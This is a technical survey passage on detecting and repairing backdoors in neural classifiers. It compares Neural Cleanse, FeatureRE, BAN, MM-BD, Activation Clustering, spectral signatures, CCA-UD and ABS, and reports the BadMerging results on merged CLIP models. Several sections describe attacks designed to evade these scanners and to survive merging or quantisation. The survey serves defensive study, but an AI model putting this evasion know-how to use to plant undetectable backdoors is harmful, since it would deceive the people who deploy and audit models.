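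They measured detection by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen infected model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. In their tests with square patches, the calibrated search beat Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned images. But it was unreliable on CIFAR-10, where its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.76 across six attacks. The 0.76 was for an ordinary BadNets patch with a 100% attack success rate. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, its AUC was 0.95 or more against four of the six attacks, though these figures come from only three models per setting. The two exceptions were a warping trigger (0.63), which worked on only 20% of images, and an adversarially computed trigger (0.55).

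Some of the triggers it detected were reflections spread across the picture, which no single fixed pattern can reproduce. Lukas and Kerschbaum explain that a backdoor makes the model generally more sensitive to perturbations towards the target class, so a search for a fixed pattern succeeds too easily for that class. The search can therefore detect a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger.

Repair is harder than detection. A repair based on Neural Cleanse's reconstructed trigger, using clean samples equal to 1% of the training data and allowed to lose at most two percentage points of accuracy, left the BadNets success rate at 13% on CIFAR-10 and 83% on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues got much better unlearning results, but they used smaller networks and, in most cases, ten times as large a share of the training data.

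Calibration assumes that a repaired model exists close to the suspect one. Attackers who can only poison data have little control over whether this is true, but those who control the whole training process have more. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested their defence against an attack they built with control over training. Detection fell to an ROC AUC of at most 0.66, and the trigger still worked on at least 75% of images after the repair.

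### Triggers outside pixel space

Some attacks use a transformation, such as a photographic filter or a slight warping of the whole picture, instead of a fixed pattern. These transformations change nearly every pixel and alter each image differently, so Neural Cleanse cannot describe them with a fixed mask and pattern of any size.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, therefore moved the search inside the network. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the model at its last convolutional layer and applies a mask and pattern to that layer's activations:

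altered activation = (1 − m) × original activation + m × t

This is the blending formula of Neural Cleanse with activations in place of pixels. The reasoning is that a trigger works regardless of what else the image shows, so the activations that carry the backdoor should take nearly the same values in every triggered image and be independent of the other activations. The triggered images would then lie on a hyperplane, a flat surface in the space of activations. The researchers plotted the activations of CIFAR-10 models infected by six attacks and found that most triggered images lay close to such a surface, while clean images did not.

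Searching among activations raises a difficulty that pixels do not. Brightness has a fixed range, but an activation can take values that no real image would ever produce, and a search free to use them could force almost any answer out of a clean model. FeatureRE avoids this by tying the search to actual images. It trains a small auxiliary network to transform clean images and takes t from the average activations that the transformed images produce. Three constraints apply:

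- The transformed images must stay close to the originals.
- Their activations within the mask must vary little from image to image.
- The mask must cover no more than about 5% of the layer.

FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the reconstructed trigger sends more than 80% of the clean images to the candidate label. Because this threshold is fixed, the verdict on one label does not depend on the others. FeatureRE could therefore handle an attack in which every class is a target, with the trigger making the model assign images from each class to the next. Neural Cleanse's outlier test has no clean labels for comparison in this case. On 20 models, half of them infected, FeatureRE classified 18 correctly.

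For the main tests on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 20 infected models for each of four attacks and compared them with 20 clean ones. FeatureRE correctly classified 98% of the models for BadNets patches, 93% for both filters and warping, and 95% for triggers computed separately for each image. Its average accuracy over all the main tests, including two on other datasets, was 93%. FeatureRE needs about ten clean samples per class, and its accuracy dropped considerably with fewer.

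The researchers then trained models specifically to break the independence between backdoor activations and the others. Detection accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The evasion also reduced the models' accuracy on clean images to 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary BadNets models. A defender might notice this difference if they know what accuracy to expect, which a user of an unfamiliar model might not.

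### Disturbing the weights: BAN

FeatureRE did worse when Xu and colleagues tested it, averaging 72.5% across three network architectures. Part of the gap comes from different attacks and models. But even for BadNets patches on the same dataset and type of network, FeatureRE found 14 of 20 infected models in their tests, whereas its inventors had found all 20 of theirs. Researchers may also tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

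Another explanation, from Xu and colleagues, is that a warping trigger has to leave a strong mark on the network's last layers because it barely changes the picture. A white square is conspicuous in the picture and leaves a weaker mark in the activations. Methods that look for strong marks in the activations can therefore miss white-square triggers, the oldest and simplest kind.

BAN also uses information from the network's weights. It first multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, which are optimised within a fixed limit to cause as many mistakes as possible on clean images. The mistakes spread over many classes in a clean model, but in an infected one they tend to fall in the target class, because the changes partly activate the backdoor without any trigger.

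The results of this step varied between runs, so BAN adds a second step. It searches for a mask over the last layer's features such that the model classifies inputs correctly using the features inside the mask and incorrectly using those outside it. The ordinary task doesn't need the features outside the mask, and a backdoor's features should be among them. BAN then runs the disturbed network on those outside features alone and checks whether its predictions concentrate on one label.

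The mask needs a size penalty. Without one, the easiest solution is to put nearly every feature inside the mask, which leaves almost nothing outside to examine. An earlier method, BTI-DBF, had this problem. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the original BTI-DBF detected 5 of 20 BadNets models and none of 20 models whose trigger was an image blended faintly into the whole picture. With the penalty added, it detected 18 of the BadNets models and all 20 of the others.

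The table gives the number of models that three methods flagged, out of 20 for each row, for one architecture (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| BadNets patch | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Blended image | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Warping | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| Trigger computed for each image | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Reduced colour depth | 0 | 12 | 20 |

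Neural Cleanse works very well on the attacks in the first three rows but fails on those in the last two. A defender who knew that the trigger was a patch would have no reason to replace Neural Cleanse. Average accuracy over all three architectures was 60.6% for Neural Cleanse, 72.5% for FeatureRE and 97.2% for BAN. Xu and colleagues also report that BAN withstood SSDT, the source-specific attack that Neural Cleanse missed entirely. However, no one in these tests trained a model specifically to defeat BAN. The attacks that Xu and colleagues call adaptive were designed to hide differences in activations, but BAN also uses the weights.

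The same disturbance can also be used to repair the model. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left the BadNets success rate at 87.8%, in line with the earlier finding that clean images rarely remove this kind of backdoor. When Xu and colleagues also trained the model to answer correctly under the disturbance, the success rate fell to 2.0% and accuracy dropped by 1.3 percentage points.

### Reducing the cost

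Neural Cleanse has to begin a search for every label, even with its early-stopping shortcut. K-arm optimisation, published in 2021, treats the labels like the slot machines in the multi-armed bandit problem, where a gambler divides a limited number of plays among machines with unknown payouts. It spends most of its optimisation steps on the labels that look most promising so far.

K-arm's search needs less compute, but it can still find only the same kinds of triggers. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wang, Mei and colleagues, K-arm classified every model correctly when the trigger was a BadNets patch. It flagged none of the infected models when the trigger was a filter, and 2 of 20 when the trigger was computed for each image.

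BAN avoids the problem by not searching label by label. It took 56 seconds on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 298 seconds for FeatureRE. On DenseNet-121, a larger network, BAN took 134 seconds and FeatureRE took 6,054. With 200 ImageNet classes, BAN took about 19 minutes.

### Detection without a trigger or clean samples

All the methods above need clean samples, and most need assumptions about what a trigger can look like. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) needs neither. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, which is then converted into a probability. The margin of a class is its raw score minus the highest raw score of any other class. For each class, MM-BD starts from random input patterns, adjusts them to make the margin as large as possible, and records the largest margin found. The adjusted patterns don't have to look like anything recognizable.

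The target class of a backdoor tends to have an unusually large maximum margin, meaning that some inputs can raise its score far above those of the other classes. This happens because the network has learned to let the trigger override everything else in the image. It holds whether the trigger is a patch, a faint overlay or a warp, because the margin is computed only from the scores. It should also hold when the trigger works on just a few source classes.

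MM-BD then tests whether the largest maximum margin is unusually high. Suppose nine classes have maximum margins between 20 and 30 and the tenth has 70. The method estimates the distribution of maximum margins from the other nine classes and uses it to calculate a p-value, the probability that the largest margin would be this high if no class had a backdoor. If the p-value is very small, the method flags the model as infected and the tenth class as the likely target. Like the anomaly index, this calculation depends on most classes being clean.

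Wang, Xiang and colleagues claim the signature only for backdoors with a sufficiently high attack success rate. This condition matters for merged models because merging can weaken a backdoor. The scan also does not recover the trigger, so the defender cannot use unlearning to remove the backdoor. The researchers instead propose capping each neuron's activation at a level chosen to preserve accuracy on a few clean samples.

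### Quantised models

Nearly all of this research examines models in the numerical format they were trained in, usually with 32 bits per weight. Many models in use have undergone quantisation, which rounds their weights to a coarser scale to save memory and time. With 8 bits (INT8), a weight can take one of 256 values, and with 4 bits (INT4) one of 16. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, the 8-bit steps are 0.01 wide and a weight of 0.4237 becomes 0.42. The 4-bit steps are about 0.18 wide, and the same weight becomes 0.36.

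Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether backdoor detection still works after this rounding. They trained two ResNet-18 models, one on CIFAR-10 and one on German traffic signs, each with a 3 × 3 white square as the trigger. They applied five defences to each model at full precision, in INT8 and in simulated INT4: Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering, STRIP, Spectral Signatures (which looks for examples with outlying activations) and Fine-Pruning (which looks for neurons that stay inactive on clean images). They report that INT8 reduced the detection rate of all five defences to 0%, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%.

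The detection rate was only 20% before quantisation, because Neural Cleanse flagged both models at full precision and the other four defences flagged neither in any format. The drop to zero therefore came entirely from Neural Cleanse losing its two detections. Pandey and Ye attribute the failures at full precision to standard settings that did not suit their models. But their protocol also gives the defences only clean images. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned training examples, and STRIP looks for triggered inputs, so these three had nothing to detect.

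On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found a trigger size of 215.6 for the target class, compared with a median of 282.1. On the INT8 model, it found exactly the same size, 27.9, for every class. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding the weights creates plateaus where the optimisation loses its direction. Coarse rounding cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the scan still worked on the traffic-sign model in INT4, which is much coarser. The researchers simulated INT4 by rounding the weights but running the calculations in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If the INT8 software passed no usable gradient back to the trigger, only the size penalty would shape it, and one would expect identical sizes for all classes. If that is what happened, a defender could convert the rounded weights back to 32-bit numbers and scan those.

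Rounding to INT4 did defeat the scan on CIFAR-10, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%. The trigger still worked on 91% of images.

The study tested one attack on one architecture, with only two infected models, so it cannot establish a general failure rate. It included no clean models, so it could not measure false alarms. Its results are still a good reason to test a scanner on the format in which a model will run. Pandey and Ye recommend scanning before quantisation, which is sensible for a defender who has the original weights. That scan is not enough on its own, because they also cite attacks whose backdoors stay dormant until someone quantises the model.

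Better scanning cannot catch every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the model. For certain simple kinds of network, the attacker can plant one that no efficient test can detect even by inspecting the weights.

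## Activation Clustering on three poisoned datasets

Neural Cleanse and its successors examine a finished model. A defender who trained the model can also examine the training data, which still contains any false examples an attacker added to plant a backdoor. Activation Clustering, a method from IBM, searches for these examples. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) assume an attacker who can add examples and choose their labels but cannot control the training itself. They believe theirs was the first method to find such examples without any trusted data.

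### Same label, different reasons

A backdoored traffic-sign network gives the label "speed limit" to both a genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a trigger sticker. It detects speed-limit features in the first but stop-sign features and the trigger in the second, so the activations should differ. Chen and colleagues look for this difference in the last hidden layer. On handwritten digits, this worked better than using all the layers, presumably because early layers respond to low-level details that have little to do with the backdoor.

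The defender first trains the network on the untrusted data, including the poisoned examples. The defender then runs each training example through the trained network, records the activations of the last hidden layer, and groups these records by label. The records can have many dimensions, which makes it hard to tell near points from far ones. The defender therefore reduces each record to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the data vary independently. Using six or fourteen numbers gave about the same results.

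The k-means algorithm then splits each class in two. It starts with two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. In the experiments, k-means put poisoned and genuine examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time. But it always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender has to work out whether one of them is poisoned.

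### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

In the most reliable test, exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. Let l be the number of examples that the new model assigns to their given label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. If l/p is below 1, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned. Suppose the cluster holds 100 images labeled as speed-limit signs, and the new model classifies 2 as speed limits and 90 as stop signs. Then l/p is 2/90, or about 0.02. The new model has not learned the trigger, so it classifies each image by the rest of its content, and its predictions also show which class the attacker took the images from. The drawback is that the defender has to train another model.

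Comparing cluster sizes takes much less computation. Clean classes tend to split roughly in half, while a poisoned class splits into a large cluster of genuine samples and a small cluster of poisoned ones. The defender sets an upper limit on the share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned, and flags any cluster whose share of the class is below that limit.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other examples in its own cluster and b its average distance to those in the other cluster. Then

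silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

The class's score is the average over all its examples. A value near 0 means the clusters overlap, and a value near 1 means they are compact and far apart. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the defender treats the smaller cluster as poisoned.

In a hypothetical class of 1,000 examples, 100 are poisoned. If k-means separates these perfectly from the rest, the smaller cluster holds 10% of the class. A defender who assumed that at most 15% could be poisoned would flag that cluster, but one who assumed at most 5% would not. If the class contained only the 900 genuine examples, k-means might split them into 430 and 470, and the smaller cluster would hold about 48%.

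For the silhouette test, suppose the poisoned examples are on average 5 units from each other and 10 from the genuine ones. Each poisoned example scores (10 − 5) ÷ 10 = 0.5. If the genuine examples are on average 8 units from each other, each scores (10 − 8) ÷ 10 = 0.2. With 10% of the class poisoned, the class score is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23, well above the threshold. Without the poison, average distances of 7.7 within the clusters and 8.3 between them would give a score of about 0.07.

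The genuine examples make up 90% of that average, so they affect it more than the poisoned ones do. If they were more varied, with an average distance of 9.5 from each other and still 10 from the poisoned ones, each would score only 0.05. The class score would fall to 0.095, and the test would miss the poisoned cluster even though it was as compact as before.

### Digits, traffic signs and film reviews

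Chen and colleagues poisoned MNIST by inverting some pixels in a corner of the image and labeling each altered digit as the next one, so an altered 3 was labeled 4 and an altered 9 was labeled 0. This put ten backdoors into one model. With 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from genuine examples with 99.97% accuracy.

The F1 score was 99.96%. This score combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that the method flags, and is low if either is low. Clustering the raw pixels instead of the activations gave an accuracy of 58.6% and an F1 score of 15.8%. Clustering the activations gave nearly the same results with 15% and 33% poison.

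The LISA dataset contains traffic signs from video taken in a moving car, which the researchers sorted into five classes. Following Gu and colleagues, they added a Post-it-like image to stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. At poison rates of 15% and 33%, Activation Clustering had an accuracy and F1 score of 100%. They did not test lower rates because the network failed to learn the backdoor when 10% or less of the target class was poisoned.

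The text experiment used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The attack added an invented signature to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative, until the poisoned reviews made up 10% of the negative class. Accuracy and F1 were again 100%. A person could also confirm the result by looking at the most common words in the smaller cluster, which included the signature as well as "good" and "fun". For images, a person can look at the average of the pictures in a cluster instead.

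These figures measure how well k-means separates the examples. A defender would need the three tests to tell whether a class is poisoned. The researchers ran these tests on poisoned and clean versions of ten classes. The table shows six of these classes, with the poisoned version first in each pair.

| Class | Share in smaller cluster | Silhouette score | l/p score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
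| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

The l/p score classified all ten pairs correctly by a wide margin. The silhouette score did worse. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes without a false alarm, but a threshold of 0.15 would have missed three, and one just below 0.10 would have flagged three clean classes. The two tests that need less computation, silhouette score and relative cluster size, both failed on warning signs, where 30% of the examples were poisoned. The silhouette score for warning signs was the same with and without poison, and their smaller cluster held almost the same share of examples as the smaller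 cluster in the clean version of digit 4.

The researchers also used the warning signs to test whether variety within a class confuses the clustering. This class includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and many other signs, and its poison came from both stop signs and speed limits. K-means still separated the poison perfectly. In another experiment, they merged 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s, and the clustering was 99.9% accurate. They think this is because training forces the network to distinguish between classes but not between kinds of example within a class. Poisoned 4s therefore stay close to genuine 4s, while the differences between 7s, 8s and 9s shrink.

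To repair the model, the defender gives the poisoned examples their correct labels and continues training on them. Repairing a digit model with 33% poison took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. The error rate for each digit, measured on a mixture of clean and triggered images, fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

### Where the clustering fails

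Later tests included lower poisoning rates. In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024) compared Activation Clustering with their own method, poisoning from a few per cent to 55% of the target class. On MNIST, Activation Clustering worked well at 20% to 30% but failed below 10%. K-means handles clusters of very different sizes badly, so it may split the genuine examples and leave a small group of poisoned ones mixed in with them. Above 50%, the poisoned examples form the larger cluster, so the method flags the genuine ones instead.

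Attackers often need to poison much less than 10% of the training data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of program code that succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

Guo and colleagues also found no size threshold that worked at every poison level. However, they judged the clusters by size alone. The retraining test might have done better, particularly where poisoned examples outnumbered genuine ones, but it cannot help if k-means has failed to separate the two.

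A different problem arises when the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so that the poison is correctly labelled. A model retrained without these images should still classify most of them correctly, because they show the labelled object. The l/p score would then be high and the cluster would pass. On MNIST, Guo and colleagues found that Activation Clustering did worse against correctly labelled poison than against mislabelled poison. But these attacks usually need more poisoned examples to work, which makes the clusters closer in size and somewhat easier for k-means to find.

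A subtle trigger can leave a weaker trace in the activations. Chen and colleagues did not test single-pixel triggers, but *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) tested one with a related method. The poisoned images were pictures of aeroplanes with one pixel changed, labelled as birds. With 250 poisoned images, the trigger worked on 74% of test images, and the scan missed 57 of the 250. With 500, the trigger worked on 90%, and the scan missed only 7. The network had apparently learned the trigger less firmly from the smaller set, so the poisoned images were harder to detect.

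Clean classes can also split unevenly. The clean versions of digit 4 and of the merged 7, 8 and 9 class both divided 30 to 70, so a defender who allowed for slightly more than 30% poison would have flagged them. A class of stop signs could also split unevenly if a minority were photographed at night. The retraining test offers some protection against such false alarms, because a model trained on the daytime signs would probably still recognise many of the night-time ones.

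### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues avoid splitting the class and give each example a score instead. For each label, the defender subtracts the average activations of the class from those of every example, then finds the direction v in which the results vary most (the top singular vector). The outlier score is

score = ((activations of the example − class average) · v)²

Poisoned examples that lie far from the rest of the class stretch it in their direction. As a result, v points roughly along the line between the two groups, and the poisoned examples score highly. In one test on CIFAR-10, the researchers added altered pictures of cars to the cat class. The largest singular value, which measures the spread along the main direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second-largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

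The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch. The defender has to set an upper limit on how many poisoned examples a class might contain, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from each class. With a limit of 100, it removes 150 examples from the invented class of 1,000, at least 50 of them genuine. It also removes 150 from every clean class. Because it does not test whether a class is poisoned, it is better suited to cleaning a dataset than to detecting an attack.

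Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

where ε is the share of poisoned examples and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. With 10% poison, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and with 1% about 24σ. This is a sufficient condition, and the researchers did not try to find the smallest constants, so the method can work with smaller gaps. It does show why small amounts of poison are harder to detect.

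The CIFAR-10 tests added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. Activation Clustering removed all or nearly all of them in most tests, and after retraining the triggers worked about as rarely as on a network trained only on clean data. In the aeroplane test it missed 57 poisoned images, but the trigger's success rate was still only 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The method also worked on a class that combined cats and dogs.

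Activation Clustering is much less effective when poisoned examples resemble the target class in the network's activations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the method found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine.

### Density-based clustering: CCA-UD

Guo and colleagues address the weaknesses of Activation Clustering with CCA-UD, which changes both the clustering and the test for poison. CCA-UD first reduces the activations to two dimensions, then applies DBSCAN, which groups points that lie close together. A point with at least 20 points nearby, including itself, starts a cluster, which expands through neighbouring points that also meet this threshold until the points become too sparse. DBSCAN determines the number of clusters itself and does not favour clusters of equal size. A small group of poisoned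 examples can therefore form its own cluster, and a varied clean class can split into several.

CCA-UD tests a cluster for poison without relying on its size. It takes the cluster's average activations and subtracts the average for trusted samples of the same class. The difference is ordinary variation if the cluster is clean, but should include the effect of the trigger if it is poisoned. The defender adds this difference to the activations of clean samples from all the other classes and lets the rest of the network classify them. If enough of them switch to the class under examination, the cluster is probably poisoned. This also works for correctly labelled poison, because the test measures the effect of the trigger and does not depend on false labels.

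Unlike Activation Clustering, CCA-UD needs trusted samples of every class, which the defender also uses to set the detection threshold. Guo and colleagues chose a threshold intended to flag 5% of clean validation samples. On MNIST, CCA-UD found between 96.6% and 98.3% of the poisoned examples in three kinds of attack, including one in which the poisoned examples had correct labels, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the genuine examples in the same class. On CIFAR-10, where the attacks included warping and a trigger that worked on only one source class, it found 99.6% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the genuine ones.

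CCA-UD was also much less sensitive than Activation Clustering to the amount of poison. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering's ROC AUC, here calculated over training examples rather than models, fell to 0.77 at the lowest poison share, about 10% of the class, while CCA-UD's stayed close to 1. The tests counted only attacks with a success rate above 90%, so they don't show how well CCA-UD finds the poison behind a weakly learned backdoor.

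### Finding a trigger in network traffic

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a network that classifies internet traffic as benign or malicious. Each input is a record of 121 features. One feature is the highest "time to live" among the data packets, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. This value was normally between 62 and 64. The researchers used 66 as the trigger, put it into 1% of the records, and labelled the malicious ones among them as benign. Adding the trigger to malicious traffic reduced the network's accuracy on it from 91.3% to 5.2%.

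The method groups records by how much each feature contributed to the network's answer. For a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, the calculation for any single record reduces to a sum of slopes times feature values, where each product is one feature's contribution. Høyheim and colleagues cluster these contributions with an algorithm related to DBSCAN and compare each cluster's average contributions with those of the largest cluster. The analyst can then see which feature sets a cluster apart, information that activations in the last hidden layer don't give directly.

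They clustered only the records that the network had classified as benign, and these formed two groups. All 3,233 records in the smaller group had the value 66, compared with 3 of more than 38,000 in the larger one. Nearly 8% of the clustered records carried the trigger, so the result does not show that clustering works when only 1% do. With a trigger that used two features, the groups separated less cleanly, and 430 triggered records ended up in the larger group.

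The researchers then removed both backdoors without retraining, by zeroing the weights from the trigger features to the first hidden layer along the paths that triggered records typically used. Accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger rose to 90.9% for the first backdoor and from zero to 90.5% for the second, while accuracy on clean traffic barely fell.

Høyheim and colleagues tested their method on only one synthetic dataset, with backdoors they planted themselves, and did not run rival methods on it. They also note that the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from an accidental correlation that the network has learned too strongly. Someone who knows network traffic has to judge whether it makes sense to call a connection benign because of its time-to-live value.

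### Testing neurons without the training data

All these methods need examples that contain the trigger. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that such data may be unavailable for public models, which rules these methods out for most people who merge such models. Clustering clean samples would not help, because they contain no poisoned group to find. The developer of a source model could scan the training data before publishing, but would have no reason to report a backdoor they had planted themselves.

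Artificial Brain Stimulation (*ABS*; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) also examines activations, but it is a model scan because it needs only the model and a few clean samples. It is based on the idea that a backdoor has to override whatever else an input shows. If a single neuron carries the backdoor, setting that neuron to the right value should produce the target class from any image, without the trigger.

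ABS tests a neuron by running the model on a clean image and varying that neuron's activation while holding all other neurons in the same layer fixed. It records how the output score of every class changes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 for an ordinary image, and the score for "car" is 0.1. When the activation reaches about 70, the score jumps to 1.2 and the model classifies the image as a car. Calculating the exact relationship takes hours for a complex network, so ABS samples a range of activation values and adds more where the scores change abruptly.

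A neuron that detects wheels might also raise the score for "car", but it would probably raise "lorry" as well. ABS therefore ranks neurons by how much more they raise the score for one class than for any other, counting only the smallest increase for each class across all the clean images. It then searches for an input pattern that drives the suspicious neuron to the critical value. If that pattern sends all the clean images to the same class, ABS reports a backdoor. The search is a form of trigger reconstruction, but targeting a specific neuron makes it less likely to settle on an ordinary feature such as an aeroplane's wing.

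Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 infected and 144 clean models, including some whose trigger was a photographic filter. With one clean image per class, ABS detected more than 90% of the infected models in most settings. Neural Cleanse depended much more on the number of samples. For triggers covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, it detected about 67% of infected models with all 50,000 training images and 20% with ten.

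Models often contain working triggers that no attacker planted, like the aeroplane pattern that Neural Cleanse found. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 such triggers in 56 models that nobody had poisoned. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

ABS also assumes that the trigger works on inputs of every class and that one neuron is enough to raise the model's output for the target class. Liu and colleagues warn that more advanced attacks may spread the backdoor over several interacting neurons, and that testing neurons in groups would greatly enlarge the search. Merging could cause the same difficulty without any effort by the attacker, because a neuron that could produce the target class alone in a source model may not do so after merging.

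## Scanning merged image models: the BadMerging tests

Merging can disable a backdoor, but it may also make one harder to find. Zhang and colleagues studied both effects in BadMerging, using CLIP image models. They fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model on different classification tasks and usually merged six of them by task arithmetic, with a coefficient of 0.3 each. The one backdoored model classified either CIFAR100 or ImageNet100, two datasets of objects and animals with 100 classes each. The other five classified car models, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pet breeds.

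### How merging weakens a backdoor

The researchers first tried four established attacks. The table gives the attack success rates for the CIFAR100 model on its own and after merging by each of four algorithms.

| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| BadNets | 100% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
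| Correctly labelled poison | 89.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trojan Attack | 100% | 8.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 20.9% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 28.3% |

Merging nearly eliminated three of the four backdoors. Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that existing attacks succeed less than 20% of the time on merged models, but Dynamic Backdoor exceeded 20% in three of its ten tests. Their later figure of "below 30%" fits their data better.

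To find the cause, BadMerging varied the backdoored model's merging coefficient between 1 and 0 and plotted the embeddings of images carrying the trigger. At a coefficient of 1, these embeddings form a compact cluster, and the merged model assigns them to the target class. The backdoored task vector enters the merge at full strength, and the other task vectors hardly interfere with it because task vectors from different tasks are nearly perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity is 0.042, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

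At a coefficient of 0, the backdoored model contributes nothing. The embeddings are spread out by what the pictures show, so nothing makes the merged model put a bear with a trigger in the target class. As the coefficient falls from 1 to 0, each embedding moves from the cluster towards the position set by the picture's content.

A backdoor that always works can almost vanish when the merge keeps 30% of its task vector, because CLIP assigns each picture to the class whose description is most similar to it. Suppose a triggered picture of a bear is more similar to the target description than to "bear" by 0.10 at a coefficient of 1, and less similar by 0.10 at a coefficient of 0. If the difference changes linearly in between, then at 0.3 it is −0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = −0.04, and the model still classifies the picture as "bear". The classification switches to the target class only above 0.5. If most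 images behave like this one, the success rate at 0.3 is close to zero rather than close to 30%. Real embeddings do not change exactly linearly, so this example is a simplification.

Attackers who anticipate merging can make a backdoor that survives it. Zhang and colleagues built one that worked on 98.14% of images when the target class belonged to the backdoored model's own task, and on 96.28% when it belonged to a task from another contributor. In the second case, the backdoored model classified CIFAR100 images, and the target class was the Acura RL from the car-recognition task. The merged model's average accuracy on clean images was 76.4% and 76.6% in these two cases, compared with 76.5% for a clean merge, so an accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. Merging more models weakened the backdoor only slightly, with success rates of 92.5% and 93.8% for eight source models.

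### Scores for clean and backdoored models

Zhang and colleagues then scanned both the merged models and the backdoored source models with Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, which looks for a class with an unusually large maximum margin. Neural Cleanse flags a model if the anomaly index is above 2, and MM-BD flags it if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Detector | Model scanned | Backdoored model's task | Clean | Target class in own task | Target class in another task |
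|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (index) | Merged | CIFAR100 | 0.89 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| Neural Cleanse (index) | Merged | ImageNet100 | 1.48 | 0.94 | 1.78 |
| Neural Cleanse (index) | Source | CIFAR100 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| Neural Cleanse (index) | Source | ImageNet100 | 0.89 | 1.57 | 0.98 |
| MM-BD (p-value) | Merged | CIFAR100 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| MM-BD (p-value) | Merged | ImageNet100 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
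| MM-BD (p-value) | Source | CIFAR100 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| MM-BD (p-value) | Source | ImageNet100 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Neither detector flagged any model, and changing the threshold would not have separated the backdoored models from the clean ones. The clean merged model with ImageNet100 had a higher anomaly index than three of the four backdoored merged models, and the clean merged model with CIFAR100 had a lower p-value than all four.

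Pairing each of the two clean merged models with each of the four backdoored ones gives eight comparisons. The backdoored model had the more suspicious Neural Cleanse index in four of them, with one tie, and the more suspicious MM-BD p-value in three. Guessing would get four right on average. For the source models, Neural Cleanse got six of eight right and MM-BD got five, but this improvement is too small to mean much with so few models.

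### How much the tests can prove

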